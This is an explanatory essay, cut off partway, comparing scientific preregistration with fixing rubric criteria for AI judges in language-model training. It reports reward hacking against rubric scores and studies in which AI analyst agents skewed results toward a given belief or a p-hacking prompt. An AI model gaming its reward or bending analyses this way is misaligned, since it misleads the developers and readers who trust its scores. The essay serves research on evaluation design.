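# What preregistration research teaches about fixing evaluation criteria in advance for AI training

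## Preregistration, AI judges and rubrics: the background

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses or methods, with a time stamp, before anyone knows the results. In 2005, medical journals made it a condition of publishing clinical trials, and psychologists and economists adopted it in the following decade. It exists because researchers who have already seen the data can often find a respectable analysis that gives the answer they hoped for, and readers of the article usually cannot tell.

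AI developers face a similar difficulty. Many language models now learn partly from the scores that another language model, an AI judge, gives to their answers. The developer can let the judge decide what counts as good for each answer, or can write the criteria beforehand and have the judge apply them. Writing the criteria beforehand resembles preregistration, and researchers have spent years measuring how well preregistration works and how people get around it. It is less clear how far their findings apply to AI training, because a model in training changes in response to whatever produces its score, while an analysis plan leaves the dataset unchanged.

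### The problem preregistration answers

Even in a simple experiment, researchers have to decide when to stop collecting data, which outliers to drop, which variables to adjust for and whether to look at men and women separately. *Preregistration*, a chapter in a textbook on experimental methods, gives the example of five decisions with five justifiable options each, which allow 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to analyse the same data. This freedom is called analytic flexibility, and most of the harm it causes occurs when researchers choose among the options after seeing the result of each one.

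Choosing an outcome after seeing the data raises the false positive rate of the standard test of statistical significance. By convention, a result counts as significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. That 5% applies to a single test chosen in advance. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) describes a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved is the most relevant. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty outcomes, it is 64%.

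P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. It is named after the p-value that the significance test produces. In a related practice called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", a researcher finds a pattern, builds a hypothesis around it, and presents the pattern as a successful test of that hypothesis. Researchers can do either without being dishonest, because people misremember what they expected and, as Nosek and colleagues point out, may sincerely believe they predicted what they only explained afterward.

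Statisticians can correct for multiple tests if they know how many the researcher ran. That correction doesn't help when the researcher ran only one test but would have run a different one had the data looked different. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths.

The textbook chapter gives a real example of the doubt this creates. In a year-long randomised trial of a mathematics app for families, the published article showed larger gains among children whose families used the app often. Because the data were open, the psychologist Michael Frank could simply compare everyone assigned the app with everyone assigned a reading activity, and he found no significant difference. The original team may have planned their analysis all along, or may have tried the simpler comparison first and dropped it. Nobody outside the team can know, but a dated plan would have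 shown which was true.

*Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* (Hardwicke and Wagenmakers, 2023) describes two functions of preregistration that match this example. It encourages researchers to make decisions without reference to the outcome, and it lets everyone else see which decisions they made that way and adjust their confidence. Researchers may still explore the data afterwards if they label it as exploration. Any departure from the registered plan is a deviation, whether or not the researcher discloses it.

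### Three strengths of preregistration

Preregistration covers commitments of very different strength. The weakest is a registry entry with little more than a trial's basic facts, which is what the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks for. Thousands of journals claim to follow its policy. According to *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, an acceptable registry must record the intervention and its comparison, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, who is eligible, how many people the trial aims to enrol, key dates, funding and a contact. Nosek and colleagues note that these standards did not require a full analysis plan. A team that registers "depression score at eight weeks" has committed to an outcome, but can still decide later how to handle patients who dropped out.

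A pre-analysis plan closes many of those gaps. It specifies in detail which hypotheses the researchers will test, which observations they will exclude, which variables they will adjust for, and what they will do if the data violate the assumptions of the chosen test. For violated assumptions, the plan can include a decision tree that, for example, checks whether a variable is normally distributed and names the test to use in each case. A detailed plan can still be a bad one. Nosek and colleagues observe that a researcher could register a plan to try one exclusion rule after another until the result is significant. The resulting p-values would be worthless, although readers could see why because the plan is public.

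Disciplines differ on whether a "preregistered" study must have a pre-analysis plan. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) explain that psychologists take the term to include a plan, while the American Economic Association's trial registry makes the plan optional and does not vet the plans it receives. About half of registrants attach one. Among 314 articles reporting randomised trials in leading economics journals, Brodeur and colleagues counted 83 as preregistered, and only 44 of those had a plan. They found signs of reduced p-hacking only where a plan existed.

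The strongest form of preregistration is the Registered Report. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before the results exist. Reviewers can demand changes, and if they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. Unlike simply posting a plan online, this process has someone other than the researchers examine the plan while it can still be fixed, and it stops a positive result from improving the odds of publication.

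### From drug trials to economics

Registries began as a way to keep track of studies. *Preregistration of animal research protocols* reports that the first ones appeared in the 1980s, mostly for research on HIV and AIDS. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, the early registries were also meant to help trials recruit participants and to prevent duplicate research.

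The push for registration came from medical journals. In September 2004 the medical editors' committee announced that its members would not publish ongoing trials that had not been registered by September 2005. *The ICMJE and URM*, an account of the committee's work, explains that trials with negative or adverse outcomes were going unpublished, and doctors were basing treatment on the trials that remained. A registry entry helps even if it contains nothing about statistics, because it proves the trial existed. That is probably part of the reason clinical entries require so little detail about analysis.

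Psychology took up preregistration after a controversy over research methods. In 2011 Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show psychic ability. Critics objected, among other things, to the lack of a detailed analysis plan and to exploratory findings presented as confirmed predictions. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) recount in *Registered reports* that some commentators then noticed that many of the same criticisms applied to mainstream behavioural science. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* had already adopted the remedy, running a form of Registered Report from the 1970s until 1992. Mainstream psychology journals began offering the format in 2013.

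The American Economic Association opened its *AEA RCT Registry* in the same year, and by the start of 2026 it listed 11,722 trials. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) counted papers with preregistered experiments in 19 economics journals. There were 7 in 2017 and 190 in 2023 (179 by another count in the same paper). Of the 519 researchers they surveyed, 86% had preregistered at least one study.

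However, not all of those trials were registered in advance. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policy, reports in *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT Registry* that about 30% of new entries were preregistered in 2013 and just over 56% in 2021 and 2022. A registry number in an article is therefore weak evidence of preregistration unless someone has checked the registration date.

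### Training a language model on a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs. A scoring procedure assigns each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Neither method works for scoring an answer to a parent's question about a feverish child.

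Developers first filled the gap with human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the move away from this method's single score, which gave little insight into why an answer had done well or badly. Meanwhile, language models had become good enough to judge answers and apply written criteria.

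*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop of this kind in full. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the training data included about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number in science. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. The GRPO algorithm then compared the 16 scores and shifted the policy towards the higher-scoring answers. The updated policy answered the next batch of prompts. One pass through 20,000 prompts produces 320,000 scored answers, far more than the developers could read, so in practice the policy learns whatever standard the judge applies.

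The simplest judge in Gunjal and colleagues' study received no criteria. It read the prompt and the answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10. A rubric-free judge like this has the same kind of freedom as a researcher with no analysis plan. It can reward thoroughness in one answer and brevity in the next, and the mark doesn't show which quality it rewarded. The alternative is a rubric, a term from educational testing for a list of weighted written criteria. In the strictest version, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion and a fixed formula combines the answers into a score. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version in which the judge saw the criteria but still gave one overall mark, which left it some discretion over how to combine them.

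On 1,000 held-out medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written grading criteria, a policy trained with a judge that saw a rubric scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained with a rubric-free judge. Some of that gap reflects information the rubric-free judge lacked, because the language models that wrote the rubrics had seen reference answers. With rubrics written without those answers, the score was 32.0%. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favor a policy trained with one. The comparison does not test whether it matters when the criteria are written, since no version of the experiment used criteria written after the answers came in.

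Criteria are precommitted if they are fixed before the judge sees the outputs it will score with them. Not all rubrics meet this condition. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes methods that apply one fixed set of principles to every prompt, methods that generate a separate rubric for each prompt, and "self-evolving" methods that revise the criteria as the policy's outputs change. Self-evolving criteria may be as explicit as the others, but they are partly based on the outputs.

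### The rubric formula

For a rubric with k criteria, write w for each criterion's weight, and let c be 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score that Gunjal and colleagues use is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all of them:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the developer has written four criteria. The policy's answer gives the right dose and explains when to go to hospital, but it rambles and never mentions aspirin, which can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children.

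| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose of a suitable medicine | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains when to seek emergency care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Warns against aspirin | 3 | No | 0 |
| Is brief | 2 | No | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 10 |

The score is 10/15, or 0.67. A judge without a rubric might have given the answer a similar score, 7 out of 10, but only the rubric shows where the answer lost points. It also sets how much each improvement would raise the score. Adding the aspirin warning would raise it to 13/15, or 0.87, while cutting the answer to a decent length would raise it only to 12/15, or 0.80.

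Small choices of wording affect what the policy is rewarded for. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) sets out a formula that allows negative weights for undesirable properties and gives credit when the answer avoids them. If the developer replaced "warns against aspirin" with "recommends aspirin" at a weight of −3, the rambling answer above would earn those three points for saying nothing about aspirin and score 13/15. The policy would then have no incentive to add a warning.

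The score also doesn't reflect anything the rubric leaves out. If the same answer went on to claim that antibiotics cure every fever, it would still score 0.67. Mahmoud and colleagues call rubric scores proxy objectives because they stand in for the quality the developer cares about and can diverge from it.

### Who plays which part

Some AI researchers already preregister in the ordinary sense. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports an evaluation whose designers feared they might quietly relax a criterion after it gave an inconvenient result. This risk is especially high for criteria written in ordinary language, which are easy to reword. Before generating any production data, the designers locked the predictions, pass/fail criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in a file whose edit history would expose tampering. This is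 closely parallel to preregistration in science because the models under test do not learn from the verdicts.

Training assigns the parts differently.

| | In a preregistered study | In training on a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The researcher | The developer, often with a language model drafting the criteria |
| Who applies it | Usually the same researcher | The AI judge |
| What it applies to | Data | The policy's answers |
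| What happens next | The researcher reports the result | An algorithm changes the policy to score higher |

In science, the same person usually chooses the analysis and reports the result, so a preregistered plan mainly restrains that person. AI training splits those tasks between a developer and a judge, and adds a policy (the model being trained), which has no counterpart in a scientific study.

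Researchers need further judges to tell whether a rising score means better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of the training judge, the model whose scores drive the training, with those of three stronger models from different companies. They call the training judge the "training verifier" and the three stronger models "reference judges". The reference judges scored the same answers on the same rubrics but had no influence on the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues treat them as a better reference, not as the truth. They also had judges compare answers for overall quality without a rubric, to catch faults that the criteria never mentioned. Both checks are meant to detect reward hacking, in which the policy raises its training score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. They found reward hacking in both medical and science training.

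Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the developer from adjusting the standard to suit the answers, and the judge from applying a different standard to each one. The policy, the model being trained, never chose the standard, and training pushes it towards whatever scores well under that standard. Does fixing the standard in advance help with the policy too?

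## Deciding whether the criteria need to be fixed in advance

Fixing criteria in advance means that someone has to write them before there are any answers to learn from, and a judge that sticks to them will ignore merits nobody thought to list. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much evaluators can change the verdict by choosing their own standard, and on whether they actually do so. There is good evidence on both points for human researchers. The experiments on AI judges are newer, and most test something slightly different.

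### What a free choice of tests is worth

The biomedical researcher who measured five health outcomes had about a 23% chance of at least one false positive even if the treatment did nothing. For k independent tests, the chance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which rises quickly with k.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 14 | 51.2% |

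The same arithmetic applies to a developer who compares a retrained model with its predecessor on ten unrelated qualities. If the retraining changed nothing, there is still a 40% chance that the two models differ significantly on at least one quality, and a 22% chance that at least one quality appears significantly improved.

Real tests are usually correlated, as two measures of depression tend to be, so the formula overstates the chance of a false positive. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, therefore simulated the choices psychologists actually make. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, usually with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

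| What the researcher is free to do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first three freedoms together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

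The simulated researcher claims success if anything works, so these figures show what the freedom allows, not how often psychologists went that far. But most researchers have more than four choices. In about 30 articles, Simmons and colleagues found that some authors discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as "too fast" while others discarded those below 300, and both cutoffs are defensible.

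They also ran a real experiment to show what such choices can produce. Students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track. After adjusting for fathers' ages, the researchers found that students who heard the Beatles were, by birth date, nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the instrumental (p = 0.040). That account is true, but it leaves out a third group who heard a children's song, many other questions the students answered, and the researchers' checks for significance after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

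Simmons and colleagues attributed such results to uncertainty about which analysis is right, combined with a desire for a significant result. They did not think bad faith was necessary. Their remedy was mainly disclosure. Only one of their six requirements for authors fixes anything in advance, which is the rule for when to stop collecting data. The others make authors list every variable and condition, and show the results without their exclusions and adjustments. Disclosure can work when a person reads the article and discounts a result that depends on adjusting for father's age. It helps much less in a training run, because the algorithm that updates the policy uses each score without checking whether it is reliable.

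### Going wrong with a single test

Running only one analysis does not remove the problem. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that one scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to many possible statistical tests.

A researcher who expects a drug to help somebody might plot the results for men and for women, then test only the group with the more striking difference. Although she runs only one test, her false positive rate is 9.8%, the same as if she had tested both groups, because she picks a group with a significant result whenever there is one. She can honestly say that she formed her hypothesis before seeing the data and did not go looking for a significant result.

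In *questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) answered a question about a study by saying it hardly mattered whether the researchers had mined their data. They had not preregistered their choices of which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make or which colours to study. Their analysis could follow from their general hypothesis while its details still depended on the data.

Researchers with no particular result in mind can also reach very different estimates from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees, and asked whether players with dark skin were more likely to get red cards. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found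 a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables. The spread was not readily explained by the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, or other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work.

This spread is evidence of how much an analyst's choices can change the result, but it doesn't show that anyone bent an analysis towards a preferred answer. Some of it probably comes from the question, which could be asking about the raw difference in red cards or the difference left after accounting for a player's position. A judge asked without a rubric which of two answers is better overall faces a question at least as ambiguous.

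### When people redefine merit

*Constructed Criteria* (2005), by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, is the human experiment closest to the situation of a free judge. Participants evaluated an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience.

Participants favoured the man by changing their view of what the job required, not by crediting him with stronger qualifications than the woman. They considered education more important to being a good police chief when the man was educated than when he was streetwise. They did not shift the criteria to favour the woman's credentials. In another experiment, about a post in women's studies, participants favoured women.

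Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants commit to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. In that group the discrimination disappeared. This is stronger evidence for precommitment than anything in the studies of data analysis above, because the experiment measured the shift in criteria directly and then tested a way to prevent it. But it was a laboratory study with fictitious applicants and no consequences for anyone. Participants also committed before they learned the fact that would have biased them, so criteria written by someone who already knows which answers came from the favoured model would not offer the same protection.

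### AI analysts follow their results

The clearest sign of AI systems adjusting their standards to their results comes from data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, and told them to use their best statistical judgment. On one question, half of the agents were given the belief that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state, and half that it weakens it. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round. It then picked one of its 100 models to report.

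In the first round, before they had seen any results, agents with opposite beliefs produced nearly identical estimates. The gap grew over the later rounds, and again when the agents chose what to report. This happened on all four questions, which also covered coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

The agents' notes show how their beliefs influenced the analysis. Two agents with opposite beliefs obtained essentially the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries were probably distorting it and added controls. Either response would look reasonable in an article. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data so that there was nothing to find, the two groups of agents still reached opposite conclusions, although the gap shrank from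 0.020 to 0.008.

The results may not explain all of the divergence. The agents may have started with the obvious models that any analyst would try first, so that their beliefs had more influence later, when they chose among more unusual models. But an agent that objects to a method only after seeing an unwelcome result is doing what preregistration is meant to prevent. Reviewers would not have caught it. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40 reports, 31 were passed by most of the human experts who read them.

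Miao and colleagues also repeated the experiment after telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and similar gaps appeared. Fixing the question was not enough to prevent the gaps because the agents still had freedom in how to answer it.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also fixed the quantity in advance, and ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the red-card one. They used a neutral prompt, prompts that called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and one that encouraged p-hacking outright. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the "implausible" one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 23% of the neutral ones, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed.

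Belief alone had only a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' study, which seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' results, but the difference may come from the study designs. Miao and colleagues required every agent to look at a hundred results before choosing one, while Bertran and colleagues let their analysts work as they liked and then counted yes-or-no conclusions. If so, a mild preference distorts an evaluation most when the evaluator can check the outcome many times.

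### Do AI judges do the same?

Evidence about analysts applies only partly to judges, because an analyst searches through a dataset over many steps, while a judge usually reads an answer once and marks it. Three experiments have studied AI systems as evaluators, and they support different conclusions.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts to fit information that should not matter. In most trials, a judge compared two summaries of the same document. The same language model had written both, with the same meaning in different words, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. In the most relevant test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels the wrong way round and then saw the correct labels. The summaries stayed the same, so a judge relying on the text had no reason to change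 its verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. In the second, it had to consider four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) before deciding which summary was better overall. The third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, works in steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
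2. The procedure locks the notes, and the judge can no longer edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. The scores, equally weighted by default, determine the verdict, and the judge must justify it from the notes.

They also padded one of the summaries with redundant text to test whether the judges would favor it for its length alone. The ranges below cover five judge models.

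| Way of judging | Verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared | Shift towards the padded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, no criteria | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Four criteria, then an overall verdict | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Four criteria with locked evidence | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

The second row suggests that a list of criteria is not enough. The criteria were in place before the judge saw anything, but they barely reduced the revisions. They increased revisions when padding was added, and the effect was similar when one summary was rewritten in a more confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns undeserved credit under headings like fluency. The criteria never changed, so the judges must have changed how they applied them. Locking the evidence took away much of their freedom to do that.

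Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to showing a judge shift its standard after the fact. The judge had committed to a verdict, learned something irrelevant, and found reasons for a different verdict. The result calls for caution, though, because the judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the article gives no confidence intervals. Oddly, judges without criteria hardly followed the false labels at first, yet reversed themselves about 80% of the time when the true ones appeared. Some of those reversals may have happened simply because the judge got a second chance to answer. Judges with locked notes also declared more ties, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judges with four criteria called most of the near-identical pairs ties too when they saw no labels.

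*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that language models acting as judges were biased by labels saying when a text was written or who wrote it. The researchers labelled 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled new (2025) and the second old (1950), but 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate changed by 16 points on the same test. On the stories, swapping labels that called one author human and the other a language model changed the two judges' rates by 16 and 22 points. None of the judges' justifications mentioned the labels, citing clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

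Preferring newer answers to factual questions can make sense, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But the judges' justifications could have included that reason and didn't, so a developer who reads them will not learn what drove the scores. The experiment shows that the judges were biased, not that they changed their criteria. They saw the labels and texts together and gave one verdict, so they had no earlier standard to abandon and may have applied the same biased standard throughout.

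If labels sway the judge, the developer can remove them, which takes less work than writing a rubric. Length and a confident tone are part of the answer, so the developer can't hide them and has to limit how the judge may use them.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in subject to Uhlmann and Cohen's work. Hoffmann and colleagues paired 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate all 172,800 matches on a 10-point scale. Because they varied every attribute independently, they could work out how much each one affected the rating. Too little experience lowered a candidate's rating by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. A woman's name or an Arabic-sounding name made almost no difference on average.

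The weights did differ between groups. The model penalised inexperience 0.071 points less for men with Arabic-sounding names than for men with European ones, and penalised a lack of reputation 0.068 points more. It penalised women less for inexperience and more for charging too little. This resembles redefining merit, but the differences are mostly hundredths of a point and do not consistently favour any group. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants changed their criteria to favour whatever credentials their preferred candidate had. The hiring study did not test for this, because the model never rated the importance of a criterion before it saw the candidate. The model may have applied the same uneven weights to every profile from the start.

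One of Hoffmann and colleagues' results counts against the need for a rubric. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the model's scores, although nobody had given the model any weights. With tidy, structured profiles, a model judging without a rubric behaved much as if it had one. There is less reason to expect the same consistency with open-ended answers, which give a judge more to choose from.

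A direct counterpart of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment would ask an AI judge to weight the criteria before and after it learns which answer it has reason to prefer, then compare the two sets of weights. None of the three experiments did this. The evidence so far shows that irrelevant cues can sway AI judges. It is plausible, but not established, that AI judges also change their standards to suit a preferred answer.

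### The case against fixing criteria

Some methodologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), reject two common claims for it. The first is that it makes statistical tests more informative by solving problems such as multiple testing. They reply that how informative a test is depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and planning in advance doesn't improve a poor match. The second is that writing a plan nudges researchers to think harder about their theories. They see little reason to expect preregistration to produce better theories.

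The objection also applies to rubrics, with little change. A developer who believes that good medical answers are long can write a precise rubric for length, lock it before training starts, follow it exactly, and still produce a worse model.

In *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021), Devezer, Navarro and colleagues make the more technical argument that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid statistical conclusion. It is insufficient because a plan can specify an invalid analysis. It is unnecessary because a researcher may use the data to choose a test, as long as the calculation accounts for that choice. For example, the researcher who tested whichever of two groups looked more promising can return her false positive rate to 5% without a plan by lowering her threshold from 5% to about 2.5%.

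Devezer and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but the researcher can make that correction only because she knows she was choosing between two groups. In what Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths, researchers often lack that information, and a plan written in advance is one way to supply it.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration because it meets this need for information. His paper *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019) starts from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. A single planned test at the 5% level is fairly severe, since a false claim passes only one time in twenty. If researchers can choose freely among ten independent outcomes, a false claim passes 40% of the time, so the same published p-value is much weaker evidence. Lakens argues that the purpose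 of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe the test was, and he does not claim that it improves the theory.

On that reading, much of Szollosi and colleagues' criticism does not apply, because they fault preregistration for not doing something Lakens never expected it to do. In a set of slides on the debate, Lakens (2025) quotes their remark that statistical problems "become irrelevant" when theory dictates the comparisons, and notes that other critics attack preregistration for the opposite reason. But theory rarely dictates that much. The red-card teams had a clear enough hypothesis and still adjusted for 21 different sets of variables between them.

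The critics' point is stronger for AI training than for science in one respect. A severe test tends to expose a bad theory because the theory's prediction fails, but a training run doesn't expose a bad rubric this way. The policy learns to satisfy the rubric, so the scores rise and the run looks successful. Fixing the criteria in advance makes the scores harder to manipulate, but someone still needs an independent reason to think that the criteria describe a good answer.

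Even supporters of preregistration concede that it is hard. According to *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, making decisions before an analysis takes practice, and writing the report afterwards takes judgment about what the researchers planned and what happened. Lakens cites a survey of 288 researchers in which the main barrier to preregistering was time.

### When commitment is worth it

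In *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess ask when a pre-analysis plan is worthwhile. In their model, an analyst sees the data and chooses which statistics to report, and a decision-maker acts on the report without being able to tell whether the analyst left anything out. The analyst could be a drug company and the decision-maker a regulator.

If the company and the regulator want the same thing, the regulator can trust the company's report, and a plan adds nothing. If they want different things, the company will report whatever favours approval, and a sensible regulator will discount even an honest success. A commitment made before the data arrive solves this problem for both sides. The regulator could write it alone if she knew as much as the company, but the company usually knows more about which outcomes the drug is likely to affect. It therefore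 makes sense for the company to propose the test and for the regulator to hold it to the proposal.

Kasy and Spiess also conclude that the analyst should register a valid test, and that the decision-maker should assume the worst about any statistic the analyst planned to report but left out. If a developer commits to five criteria and publishes results on four, a reader should treat the fifth as a failure.

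For AI training, this suggests looking first at who gains from a high score and who relies on it. A team that needs a good result to release a model has different interests from the customers and regulators who will read the result. The team also controls the judge and can reword its prompt until the scores look right. These are strong reasons to fix the criteria, the judge and its prompt beforehand. The criteria should come from people who know what a good answer contains, such as physicians for a question about a child's fever, and the developer should not be able to revise them after seeing the scores.

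The case for fixing criteria in advance is weaker for a developer who is trying out ideas, reads the answers personally and reports to nobody. The developer has no outside reader to reassure and may learn from early answers which criteria are worth having. Under Kasy and Spiess's model, a plan would be of little use here, but the model assumes that the analyst selects knowingly. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants and the researchers described by Simmons and colleagues were misleading themselves as well as others, and a developer who hopes that a month's work has succeeded can do the same. Writing a short, dated note of what would count as improvement takes a few minutes and protects against some of this self-deception.

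## Estimating how much bias preregistration alone removes

The simplest form of preregistration is a dated note of what would count as success. As with such a note, nobody outside the team reviews the plan for most preregistered studies before the data come in. Several groups of researchers have estimated how much bias this unreviewed preregistration removes, and their results conflict. In psychology and economics, it seems to reduce bias little by itself, while in drug trials it is associated with clearly less bias. The results probably differ because the registrations committed people to different things and each group measured bias differently.

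### Looking for traces of bias

Nobody can tell from a single article whether its authors p-hacked, so researchers look for traces of p-hacking across hundreds of articles.

One sign of bias is an implausibly high share of positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that researchers commonly aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. Even if every hypothesis were true, a fifth of their studies would fail to confirm it. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should report a smaller share of positive results than other studies do.

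But the share of positive results also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true and on how powerful the studies are:

share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × false positive rate

Here t is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose half are true, and researchers who don't preregister have 60% power and a false positive rate of 30%, which is about what three of the freedoms in Simmons and colleagues' simulation produced. The share of their results that are positive is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30%, or 45%. Suppose researchers who preregister keep the false positive rate at 5% and recruit larger samples, which raises their power to 85%. Their share is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5%, which is also 45%, even though false positives have fallen from a third of all positive results to about one in eighteen.

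Researchers also compare effect sizes, often expressed as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. P-hacking inflates published effects. So does publication bias, the tendency of significant results to get published more often than others, because in a small study only a large estimate reaches significance. Less bias should therefore mean smaller published effects. But effects also vary with a study's topic and design, so a comparison means little unless the two groups of studies examined similar things in similar ways.

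The third method checks for bunching just above the threshold for statistical significance. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a z-statistic, and a result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This threshold is only a convention, so results just above 1.96 should be about as common as results just below it. If many more are just above, either researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or results just below the threshold went unpublished. A caliper test takes only the results in a narrow window around the threshold, such as 1.46 to 2.46, and counts how many are significant.

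Bunching is less sensitive than the other measures to how many hypotheses are true, but it can't separate p-hacking from selective publication, and it misses some p-hacking. Stopping at the first significant analysis contributes to a jump at 1.96, but running ten analyses and always reporting the lowest p-value does not, because that method doesn't use the threshold.

### Little difference in psychology and economics

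*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, makes the closest comparison in psychology. It paired each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The preregistered studies had all earned a journal's badge or a prize for preregistration, and none were Registered Reports.

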